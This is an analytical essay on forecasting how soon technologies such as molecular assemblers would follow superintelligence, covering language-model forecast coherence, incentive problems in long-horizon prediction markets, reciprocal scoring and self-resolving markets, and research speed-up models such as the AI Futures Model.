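Language models often make incoherent forecasts. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against models' forecasts of stock returns, and found substantial incoherence. It grew when the events had more logical connections, and irrelevant details in a question could increase it tenfold. A question about superintelligence usually comes with a lot of background, so the same model might forecast quite different delays depending on how the question introduces the subject.

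The best models do much better on self-contained problems. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short records, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine. In separate conversations, each model estimated the probability of an outcome, the probability of each hidden cause, and the probability of the outcome given each cause. Combining the last two with the law of total probability should reproduce the first. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. It was several times larger for Claude Haiku 5.5, and models that reasoned longer weren't more consistent.

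Potash knew the correct answer to every problem, so he could compare consistency with accuracy. In all seven models, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors. When a model's answers conflicted badly, its direct estimate was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when its answers agreed closely. Rephrasing the question and asking again would have helped the models whose inconsistencies largely averaged out, but not those that kept making the same mistake.

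A consistent forecaster can still be wrong. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of removing contradictions from forecasts made by GPT-5.1 with web search. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Moving the probabilities to the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction but improved the score by only 2.8%. Asking a language model without special training to reconcile the answers also removed every contradiction, but made the score 4% worse.

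Yuan and colleagues then trained a small model to adjust each forecast after reading the reasoning behind it. This removed 82–90% of the inconsistency and improved the score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. A person who finds that their forecasts for an assembler are inconsistent should therefore recheck the arguments behind each number, because scaling the numbers until they fit would hide the mistake.

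### What AI forecasters can contribute

AI systems are now about as accurate as superforecasters on questions that settle soon. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

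Parity on these questions is weak evidence of how well AIs can forecast what follows superintelligence. An AI can learn how often governments fall or share prices rise from thousands of past cases, but it has no past cases of superintelligence to learn from. The blogger Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, points out that we have less data on how these systems handle long-term, society-wide and truly strange events. He asked two of them how likely the US and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, and they answered 1% and 2.2%. Alexander didn't give up on the idea, partly because AI experts have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters in the past.

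A forecaster can also win a contest through a lucky bet on one hidden fact. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) illustrates this with a series of coin flips. A hidden fair coin determines whether all the later flips have a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. A calibrated forecaster gives heads a 50% chance on every flip, while a bold one always gives it two thirds. On the log score in base 2, the calibrated forecaster gets −1 per flip. The bold one averages −0.92 if the later flips favour heads and −1.25 if they don't. The bold forecaster is worse on average but will win a long contest about half the time.

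Questions about AI also share a hidden factor, which is how fast AI is improving. A system that always bet on rapid progress would have done well on many of them lately, and its record would look like hundreds of separate successes. Forecasts about the world after superintelligence would be even more closely linked. If superintelligence speeds up laboratory work enormously, the forecast dates for assemblers, rejuvenation and fusion power will all tend to be too late.

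AI forecasters can cheaply answer many versions of a question, which few people would pay a team of superforecasters to do. Alexander's test forecast, on whether colds will become half as common by 2040, took five minutes and cost $8. At that price, someone could ask how long a technology would take to arrive after a superintelligence created in 2028, 2035 or 2060, with and without a treaty, and check whether the answers fit the overall forecast.

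An AI can also answer the causal question directly. Alexander's example is a forecast of whether the Democrats would win a US presidential election if they nominated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. An AI might give her a 90% chance, compared with 50% for Gavin Newsom, only because her nomination would suggest that the economy was in crisis and voters blamed the Republicans. Newsom could still be the stronger candidate in any given situation. After reading a draft of Alexander's post, the company FutureSearch added an option for explicitly causal forecasts. Nobody can score those forecasts in the usual way, because the party nominates only one candidate, just as the first superintelligence will arrive on only one date.

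## What a bet on a distant, conditional question pays

A trader who can reason well about a conditional question may still have little incentive to do so. Careful research is worthwhile only if correcting the market's price earns more than the same money and effort would earn elsewhere. Bets about the world after superintelligence tend to have small payouts that arrive late, and by then the winnings may be worth less than the stake is worth today.

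### The fair price of a called-off bet

The usual way to trade on a conditional question is a called-off bet, in which everyone gets their money back if the condition fails. Let *A* be the arrival of superintelligence by 2040 and *B* the arrival of an assembler within two years of it. A share costs *q*. It pays 1 if both *A* and *B* happen and nothing if only *A* happens. If *A* doesn't happen, the trader gets *q* back. The expected profit is:

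P(*A* and *B*) × (1 − *q*) − P(*A* and not *B*) × *q* = P(*A*) × (P(*B* | *A*) − *q*)

This is zero when *q* equals P(*B* | *A*), so the fair price is the conditional probability. A trader can work out that price without any view on whether superintelligence will arrive by 2040.

The profit from correcting a wrong price depends on P(*A*). If a share costs 0.40 and the right price is 0.60, buying it earns 0.20 on average when *A* is certain, 0.10 when *A* has an even chance, and 0.01 when *A* has a 5% chance. The research needed to find the right price takes just as long in every case. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) points out that an honest answer still maximises a forecaster's expected score when there is only a small chance that anyone will score it. However, a forecaster can answer honestly without doing much research.

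Manifold's assembler question resolves to "Other" in awkward cases, such as assemblers being impossible, and everyone who holds a delay answer then loses. A called-off bet would refund them instead. The eight delay answers together cost 0.985. Ben Snodin estimated in 2022 that advanced nanotechnology had a 50% chance of being physically possible. If the same chance applies to assemblers, he should pay at most 0.50 for all eight answers. With refunds, he could accept the current prices without contradicting himself.

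### Money that waits until 2070

Someone who pays 0.90 in 2026 for a share that is certain to pay 1 in 2070, when the assembler market is due to close, makes 11% in 44 years, or about 0.24% a year. Almost any other use of the money is better, so the price could stay at 0.90 even if every trader knew the share would pay 1. The same is true of play money, since a trader can instead stake the mana on questions that settle next month.

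This leaves a range of prices that nobody has a reason to correct. If a trader can earn a return *r* elsewhere and has to wait *T* years, buying "yes" at price *q* makes sense only when P/*q* is greater than (1 + *r*)^*T*, where P is the true probability. Buying "no" makes sense only when (1 − P)/(1 − *q*) is greater than the same number. With a true probability of 50% and a return of 4% a year elsewhere, the range is:

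| Wait until the bet pays | Prices that nobody corrects |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 48% to 52% |
| 5 years | 41% to 59% |
| 10 years | 34% to 66% |
| 44 years | 9% to 91% |

Traders can avoid the wait by selling their shares early, if somebody will buy them at a better price. But then they are betting on what other traders will think, and the assembler market may have no buyers.

Waiting also distorts the comparison between answers because they pay at different times. "Less than one day" could pay almost as soon as superintelligence exists, while "731 days or more" might not pay until somebody builds an assembler decades later. If two answers are equally likely, but one pays in a year and the other in thirty years, shares in them are worth 0.48 and 0.15 today at 4% interest. Since the prices have to add up to 1, they would settle near 76% and 24%, and a reader would conclude that a long delay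 was unlikely.

### Winnings that are worth less

A similar problem arises when the bet itself is about an event that changes what money can buy. Let *p* be the probability that a bet wins, and *v* the value of a unit of money in the worlds where it wins, compared with the worlds where it loses. A buyer gains 1 − *q* in the first case and loses *q* in the second, so the bet breaks even when:

*p* × *v* × (1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*) × *q*

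Solving for the price gives *q* = *pv* / (*pv* + 1 − *p*). If *p* is 50% and money is worth a fifth as much when the bet wins as when it loses, the price is 0.1/0.6, or about 17%.

A reader would need to know *v* to recover the probability from a price, and it is unclear even whether *v* is above or below 1. If superintelligence makes most goods nearly free, extra money may hardly matter. But if it makes human labour worthless, people may depend on their savings, and money could matter more than it does now. A price of 50% would imply a probability of 83% if *v* is 0.2 and 33% if *v* is 2.

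At the extreme, the bettor dies in the worlds where the bet wins, so *v* is zero and the fair price is zero at any probability short of certainty. Lehmann gives the example of employees who estimate whether their firm will go bankrupt. A bankrupt firm can't pay them for being right, so their best answer is always zero. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists several Manifold questions of this kind, including one on how AI would kill everyone if it did. A reader replied that traders in many of these markets can't benefit from a "yes", so the prices are "mana-weighted polls".

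Many markets on AI disasters are less extreme. Manifold's *What will be true about AGI and longevity in 2040?* shows a 20% chance of unfriendly or unaligned AGI. A national emergency in one country and a marked slowdown in AI development would be enough for a "yes", so many winners could survive. One trader still asked whether people bet against it because they wouldn't be alive to collect. Suppose the true chance is 30% and the bettor dies in a third of those cases. Counting only the cases the bettor survives, the break-even price is 0.2/0.9, or 22%, which is below the true 30% but well above zero.

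### Can this explain the spike at 181–365 days?

In a market with several answers, each answer's price is proportional to its probability times the value of money if that answer wins. On the assembler market, each of the eight delay answers can win only in worlds with a superintelligence. If money loses the same share of its value in all of those worlds, the loss doesn't change the eight prices relative to one another.

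The 51% price on "181–365 days" therefore can't come from a general fall in the value of money. A trader with smooth beliefs about the delay would settle on that price only if mana were about sixteen times as valuable when the assembler arrived on day 181 as when it arrived on day 180. Discounting can't explain the price either, since half a year at 4% interest changes the value of a payment by only 2%.

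The long wait helps explain why nobody has removed the spike. A trader who thinks "181–365 days" has a 20% chance can buy "no" for 0.49 and expect 0.80 back, a gain of 63%. That is a good return of about 10% a year if the market pays out in 2031, but only 1.1% a year if it pays out in 2070. The market is also thinly traded, so the sums involved are tiny.

The price of "Other" is harder to explain. Anyone who accepted a 50% chance that assemblers are impossible could buy "Other" at 0.015 and expect 33 times their stake, or more than 8% a year even with a wait until 2070. Traders may be far more confident than Snodin that assemblers are possible, or they may doubt that anybody will ever declare them impossible and pay out. The price may also be the result of neglect.

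### RAND's assessment of markets on AGI

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view of markets on AGI. Language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers then checked and revised. They write that forecasting platforms react to news faster than annual surveys and are well calibrated on well-specified, short-term questions. They also list several weaknesses on long-term questions, the first being that bettors' money is locked up until the question resolves. This objection applies to Manifold but not to Metaculus, where forecasters stake no money, though they also have to wait decades for their scores.

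Sarma and colleagues also argue that platforms have to replace "AGI" with a narrower, checkable test. Narrower targets tend to be easier to reach, so the markets probably give earlier dates than surveys with broader definitions do. But a checkable test can still be hard to pass, like assembling the model car in Metaculus' harder AGI test.

Manipulation is another worry. People with a stake in AI companies may want to change what the public believes about AI timelines, and moving the price in a thinly traded market on a distant question is a cheap way to do it. Other traders would ordinarily profit by moving the price back, but they have little reason to if the profit is decades away.

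RAND advises using forecasts to prepare for a range of scenarios instead of planning around a single estimate. It also recommends supporting forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones. Other researchers have tried to fix the incentives.

### Interest on stakes

The simplest fix is for the platform to pay interest on the money in a bet. If it pays the rate a trader could earn elsewhere, and pays it whether the bet wins or loses, waiting costs the trader nothing. The condition for buying "yes" becomes P > *q*, however long the wait, and the range of uncorrected prices disappears. A platform could also lend traders part of their stake until the question settles, but it would lose money if they couldn't repay.

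*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes an experiment on this idea. Participants receive private information about an event and trade "yes" and "no" contracts for ten rounds. They can also put their money into a safe or a risky investment outside the market, so they face the same choice between uses of their funds as real traders. In some versions, they earn interest on the market value of their contracts, calculated at the final price. Using the final price could create a new problem, because someone who holds many "yes" contracts would earn more interest by pushing it up.

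Interest removes the cost of waiting but doesn't increase the reward for research. A profit of 0.10 that arrives in 44 years is worth less than 0.02 today, discounted at 4% a year. Interest also doesn't help a trader who expects money to be worthless when the bet pays.

### Forecasting the other forecasters

Paying people before anyone knows the answer would avoid both problems. *Save 2050* (2026), which proposes a platform for very long-term predictions, compares this to a futures exchange, where traders settle gains and losses every day instead of waiting for delivery. The difficulty is choosing what to base these early payments on, and *Save 2050* suggests intermediate indicators and the consensus of later forecasters.

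One method of using a consensus is reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict another group's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version in which an organiser recruits forecasters with good records and divides them into separate teams. Each person's reward depends on how close their forecast is to the other team's median. The method can also reward answers to causal questions.

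Ideally, forecasters expect the other team to work hard, so they look for the truth as the best guess at that team's answer. But people can also agree without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all answer zero, all answer 100 million after a quick search, or all answer 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. If they know that at least one of them always does the serious modelling, only 500 million is stable.

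Karger and colleagues consider other ways the method could fail. Friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers in advance. Someone with private information might leave it out because the other team wouldn't know it. Large teams reduce the second risk. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

Shared bias is a more serious threat to a forecast about superintelligence. In the mathematical model behind the method, a forecaster's best answer is a weighted average of what they believe and what they expect others to answer. The model assumes that everyone's information is unbiased, so these two values are the same. But a forecaster might think an assembler would follow in two years and expect the other team to answer ten. If the prize matters three times as much to them as the truth does, their best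 answer is (2 + 3 × 10)/4, or eight years, and the organiser never learns that they believed two.

People also misjudge what others think. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's forecasts of AI risk.

### How reciprocal scoring performed

Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021. Everyone forecast the same ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win prizes for accuracy, a second for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. A panel of 17 superforecasters answered as well. These are the median errors on a standardised scale, where lower numbers are better:

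| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scoring against the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against the outcome for the central forecast. Across the whole range of each forecast, it improved on the lottery group by about two thirds as much as scoring against the outcome did, a statistically significant difference. The whole range matters more than the central forecast for a question about a delay.

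Lehmann objects that participants predicted the answers of superforecasters, whom they had reason to think better informed than themselves. Two teams of equals would have less reason to treat each other's answers as a guide to the truth. The questions were also about the near future, where anyone can look up recent figures. Superforecasters have a record of being right about such questions, but no group has a record of predicting how long after superintelligence a technology would arrive.

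Simpler schemes of this type have sometimes made answers worse. In one experiment Lehmann describes, players earned money when their reports matched, and they soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more. People on a fixed wage were more truthful. After reviewing more than 25 such methods, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend any of them yet, largely because most participants can't understand how they work.

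### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) uses the last forecast in a market as a substitute for the answer. People give probabilities one at a time, each after seeing all the earlier ones. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last.

The market pays each person for improving on the previous forecast, as judged by the last one. If the probability goes from *q*₀ to *q*₁ and the last forecast is *r*, the payment is:

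*r* × ln(*q*₁/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀))

Someone who raises the probability from 40% to 60% earns 0.16 if the last forecast is 70%, and loses 0.16 if it is 30%. The last few people get a flat fee instead, because their forecasts could influence the last one too much. If the organiser wants about 20 scored forecasts and flat fees for the last five people, the market should have a 1/25 chance of ending after each forecast. Each person then has an 18% chance of getting the flat fee.

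A market like this could pay traders within weeks, while they are still alive and money still has its present value. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. If everyone repeats the previous forecast, they all earn nothing.

The proof assumes that people start from the same prior beliefs, reason perfectly and have information that is independent conditional on the true answer. Forecasters of superintelligence disagree about basic assumptions and read many of the same reports. If they share a mistake, the last forecast will probably contain it and the market will reward it. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) considers the design for group decision-making and concludes that honesty isn't guaranteed unless people start from the same prior beliefs.

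Srinivasan and colleagues did not test their market, but Lehmann reviews two experiments with similar ones. In the first, people saw draws from an urn and traded play money on the share of black balls. Self-settling markets, which paid the closing price, were as accurate as markets that paid according to the urn's actual contents. But very few participants passed a test on the rules, so they may have traded as if both markets were ordinary. In the second experiment, which had only 78 participants, self-settling markets did slightly worse than an ordinary market, and on yes-or-no questions they were no better than chance.

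### Questions that settle sooner

Payment for a distant forecast can also depend on a near-term question. In a method called choice-matching, each person answers both. Lehmann's example pairs the share of energy that will come from fusion in 2100 with whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. People earn money for their own accuracy on the 2030 question and for the average accuracy on it of everyone who gave the same answer about 2100. A fusion sceptic should therefore answer honestly about 2100, to be grouped with the people whose 2030 forecasts the sceptic trusts most.

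This works only if people expect the two answers to go together. When researchers in Warsaw paired a question about paying for solar panels with one about reforestation, 54% of the people they surveyed expected support for the two to go together, and 25% expected the opposite. A near-term milestone in nanotechnology would have a similar problem. Two forecasters might both expect slow progress until 2030 but for different reasons. One might think the work is too hard at any level of intelligence, and so predict a long delay after superintelligence. The other might think the work is too hard for people, but predict that a superintelligence would finish it within months.

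Organisers could instead give more weight to the distant forecasts of people who do well on near-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* tests this approach using 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that have now resolved. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so it gave no reason to prefer the optimists or the pessimists.

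Scores on the settled questions may also reward the wrong skill. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. On four AI benchmarks, where change was fast, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Questions about the world after superintelligence are more like the benchmark questions. More of the tournament's questions settle in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

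## Estimates built on how much AI speeds up research

Crowd forecasters have little reason to work hard on a question that may not be settled until 2070, so some researchers calculate an answer instead. The basic method is to divide the years a technology would still take at today's pace of research by how many times faster AI would make that research. If an assembler is forty years away at today's pace and superintelligence makes research a hundred times faster, the delay is 40/100 of a year, or about five months.

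### The work that AI can't speed up

Dividing one number by the other assumes that every part of the work gets faster. But some chemical reactions take hours however clever the chemist is, and a new instrument takes time to build. A better formula treats this slow work separately:

*delay = R × (s + (1 − s)/m)*

Here *R* is the number of years of work left, at today's pace, when superintelligence arrives, *s* is the share of that time that AI can't shorten, and *m* is the factor by which AI speeds up the rest. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors.

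These are the delays when *R* is forty years. The numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured *R* or *s* for an assembler:

| Share that AI can't speed up | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 years | 0.4 years | 0.04 years |
| 2% | 4.7 years | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 10% | 7.6 years | 4.4 years | 4.0 years |
| 30% | 14.8 years | 12.3 years | 12.0 years |

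If AI makes all but the slow share of the work a hundred times faster, cutting that share from 10% to 2% shortens the delay by more than three years. Raising the speed-up to a thousand times, with the slow share still at 10%, shortens it by only four months. Once the speed-up is large, a forecaster learns more from studying the slow share than from studying the speed-up.

The median delay on Manifold's assembler market is about eleven months. For a delay that short, even if superintelligence did all the thinking instantly, the slow steps would have to take at most eleven months in total, which is 2.3% of forty years. Someone who believes that building and testing the equipment alone would take two years should expect a longer delay, however fast they think the AI would be.

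The share of research that stays slow could also change. A superintelligence might find a design that needs fewer experiments, or run a thousand of them at once. A slow step lengthens the delay only if other work has to wait for it.

### A century of progress in ten years

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies this kind of reasoning to technology as a whole. It argues that AI could fit a century of progress into a decade, as if everything invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in ten years.

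The argument is that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of thinking that AI systems can do grows about 25-fold a year, as companies buy more chips and run models more efficiently. AI contributes little at first, but once it contributes about as much as all human researchers, total research effort starts to grow at roughly AI's rate. Technological progress then accelerates, even if AI never becomes better at improving itself.

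Ideas get harder to find as a field matures, so a tenfold increase in research effort wouldn't keep progress ten times faster for long. By a rough calculation, fitting a century of progress into a decade might require about 1,310 times today's research effort by the end. This assumes that effort would otherwise grow 5% a year, becoming about 131 times larger over the century, and that progress is proportional to effort at any given level of technology, so going ten times faster takes ten times as much effort at every stage. AI labour that had just matched all human researchers and kept growing 25-fold a year would reach 1,310 times today's effort in a little over two years.

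The argument can therefore hold even if returns diminish steeply. Work that AI can't speed up is a bigger problem for it, because laboratories and test equipment don't grow 25-fold a year. If such work makes up more than 10% of the total, a century of progress can't fit into a decade, however much thinking AI does.

A century of progress in a decade is an average speed-up of ten. At that rate, an assembler that needed forty more years of work would take four. Manifold's median implies a speed-up of about 44 for the same work. Forethought's decade could also begin before superintelligence, so some of that work might be finished before the assembler delay starts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

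### From superhuman programmers to superintelligence

The most detailed models of research speed-ups cover the period often called takeoff, which runs from the point where AI can do all of an AI company's programming to the arrival of superintelligence. The assembler delay begins when takeoff ends, so the models don't estimate that delay, but they do show what happens when researchers try to put numbers into the formula.

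Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, published an early version as part of the research for *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress. They split the interval into three steps and estimated how long each would take human researchers working without AI help or extra computing power. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work at the start and end of each step:

| Step | Human researchers alone | Speed-up at the start | Speed-up at the end |
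|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman programmer to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 | 25 |
| Superhuman AI researcher to vastly better AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | 250 |
| Vastly better AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 | 2,000 |

The three steps add up to 118 years of human work. Dividing each by its starting speed-up gives a total of almost two years, and dividing by the final speed-up gives three to four months. Kokotajlo and Lifland let the speed-up rise during each step and ran simulations, which gave a median of about a year. Their estimates were very uncertain, and the 80% range for the last step alone ran from 2.4 to a million years of human work.

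They also estimate that their superhuman programmer, which makes coding about a hundred times faster, would make overall progress only five times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. The speed-up formula gives the same answer if about 19% of the work doesn't get any faster.

### How the AI Futures Model works

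Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, replaced this method in December 2025 with the *AI Futures Model*, which has three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire programming staff. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes the human researchers unnecessary too. In the third, AI improves itself until it runs into limits or reaches superintelligence by the group's strict definition.

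Progress after the first stage depends mainly on "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, which improves the AI and, in turn, its taste. But each improvement takes more research than the last because the easier ideas have already been found. The model compares these two effects by measuring whether each doubling of the research speed-up takes more or less time than the one before.

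If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings take about 13 months when each takes 0.7 times as long as the last, and almost nine years when each takes 1.2 times as long. The 2025 forecast used a ratio of about 0.7. In the new model's median case, the ratio is 1.2, counting improvements in taste alone, although successive doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. The model also includes growing computing power, so takeoff is usually faster than a ratio of 1.2 would suggest.

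With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year, and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% on his own judgment, which moved the median from more than three years to less. His main reasons were that the model leaves out AI's effects on chip-making and the wider economy, and that companies with abundant AI labour could choose research that needs less computing power.

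### What changed in 2026

The expected start of takeoff moved much earlier during 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved it again, to November 2027. Lifland's median was January 2030 and Halstead's was January 2029.

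In the August update, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. He assumed that the part of the speed-up due to AI, which is the speed-up minus one, doubles every five months. It has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This simple calculation gives May 2028, six months later than his overall median.

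In the same update, the AI Futures Project made takeoff slower in its forecasting model. A better algorithm helps only after a company has trained a new AI model with it, so the group began to simulate the training runs, which reduced the chance of a very fast takeoff. Halstead also allowed for unknown steps that have to happen one after another. He gave a 25% chance that, because of such steps, it would take at least six months to get from an automated coder to TED-AI, an AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. Both changes add slow work of the kind that *s* represents.

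In November, METR reported that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

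They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's median had been around 2030, according to thezvi. Thezvi puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

The November update focuses on that milestone rather than the whole interval from automated coder to superintelligence, but it includes a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson. The model predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can keep AI progress accelerating. Whether it can is the main point in dispute, so the one-year figure doesn't establish how long takeoff would last.

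Lifland and colleagues also kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Also requiring a match to a lower estimate for May made the date later, because the acceleration then looked less steep. The method relies on simulations that were very unlikely under the model, where a mistake in the model could matter most. The group is still trying to work out why its model was wrong.

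### Why the forecasts assume nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project used to be unclear about whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI development. Some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed no slowdown, but the model's documentation implied that the forecasts accounted for one. In August they decided to forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible, which they consider more informative than mixing technical estimates with guesses about politics.

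The condition can matter a lot. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that the group recommends rather than predicts, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. An unconditional forecast has to account for the chance of such a slowdown. If that chance were 30%, and a slowdown ruled out a takeoff of less than three years, Lifland's 60% chance of such a takeoff would drop to 42%.

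Smaller slowdowns might have less effect than they appear to. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested this in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. A 60-day wait for every new model delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Research continues during the wait with an older model that is only slightly worse, so most of the waiting time isn't lost.

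A slowdown before superintelligence could also shorten the assembler delay, if governments let weaker AI keep working on chemistry in the meantime.

### Slow experiments, scarce computing power and harder ideas

FutureSearch contributed to the forecasts behind *AI 2027* but expected the scenario's events to happen much later, partly because real-world experiments can take weeks, months or years, and researchers need the results to decide what to do next. For the step from superhuman programmer to superhuman AI researcher, its forecasters estimated 0.55 years, only about three months longer than Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3 years.

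Computing power is a bigger unknown. AI can supply huge amounts of research talent, but each experiment in AI research also needs chips. Astral Codex Ten argues that nobody knows how research would progress with far more talent than computing power, and that progress could stall or "go vertical".

The possible answers vary widely, even for a single case such as a company that gets a thousand times more research talent but no extra chips. If half of its research time is spent waiting for experiments, and talent can't shorten the wait, the speed-up formula limits the gain to a factor of two. But better researchers can also choose experiments they learn more from. If this made progress grow with the square root of talent, the company's research would go about 32 times as fast.

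The economic objection is that ideas are getting harder to find. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports Luis Garicano and Alex Imas's finding that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last. It also cites the writer Ramez Naam, who argued in September that diminishing returns would make acceleration ever more expensive and that there was no sign of acceleration yet. METR's report has since estimated that progress has doubled in speed. That is still below the threefold acceleration to which experts surveyed by METR (2025) gave a 20% chance before 2029.

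The AI Futures Model already includes diminishing returns, so they explain less of the disagreement between forecasts than they appear to. In its median case, they outweigh improvements in research taste, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Many simulations still produce fairly short takeoffs because computing power keeps growing and the starting speed-up is already high.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion cites as an opposing view, argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI once failed at simple addition and has since solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. This is good evidence that *m* can be very large, but much weaker evidence about *s*, because mathematicians rarely have to wait for experiments. Chemistry should have a larger slow share than mathematics, and probably than AI research.

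### The argument for twenty years

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* combines several of these limits into a timeline for recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop better AI systems. The post argues that AI could automate this process by 2028–2032 but might not set off an explosive takeoff until the 2040s.

The post argues that today's language models can reason 100 to 1,000 times faster than people, but learn deep new skills only when a company trains the next model, which takes weeks or months. Automating the people involved wouldn't help much, because most of that time is spent waiting for chips to finish the training run. More chips would shorten the wait, but the post predicts that growth in computing power will slow sharply from about 2032, because the machines that print the finest circuits are scarce and many new chips will by then only replace old ones.

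AI would then have to expand industry before it could learn much faster. In the post's timeline, robots that build more robots eventually take over the construction of chips and data centres. Once this industry doubles every year, computing power grows about a thousandfold in ten years. That happens between 2044 and 2050, 16 to 18 years after self-improvement began. Training then takes a thousandth of the time, and breakthroughs that would have taken centuries take months.

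The post presents this as an upper bound. A breakthrough that lets AI learn as it works could start a takeoff at any time, and the post gives a 50% chance of one by 2032. Two replies to the post would each lower the bound if correct. One reader said that Nvidia's planned chips and rival manufacturers make a severe slowdown unlikely, and another expected investors to pay for robot factories before the robots were profitable.

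Even if the whole timeline is correct, the wait for an assembler after superintelligence could be short, because the twenty years come before superintelligence. By then AI would have done centuries' worth of ordinary research, and a far larger industry would exist to build what it designed. Someone who expects a slow takeoff can therefore expect an assembler soon after superintelligence, or perhaps before it.

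### Evidence that would separate the two sides

If AI progress sped up while computing power grew slowly, that would be strong evidence against the sceptics. METR's report provides some evidence against them, because it rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration in late 2025, but computing power was still growing quickly at the time. Astral Codex Ten expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028, and the years after it should be a better test. If progress slows along with the supply of chips, abundant AI talent isn't a good substitute for chips.

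Researchers could also watch how long each doubling of the research speed-up takes. Shorter doublings after companies have automated programming would be evidence for a fast takeoff, and longer ones would support Garicano and Imas. This requires better data than staff surveys. Anthropic's employees reported that AI's effect on their coding speed rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, but Lifland and colleagues think the employees probably overestimate it. The most important sign for the twenty-years argument would be a model that learns deep new skills while working, without another training run.

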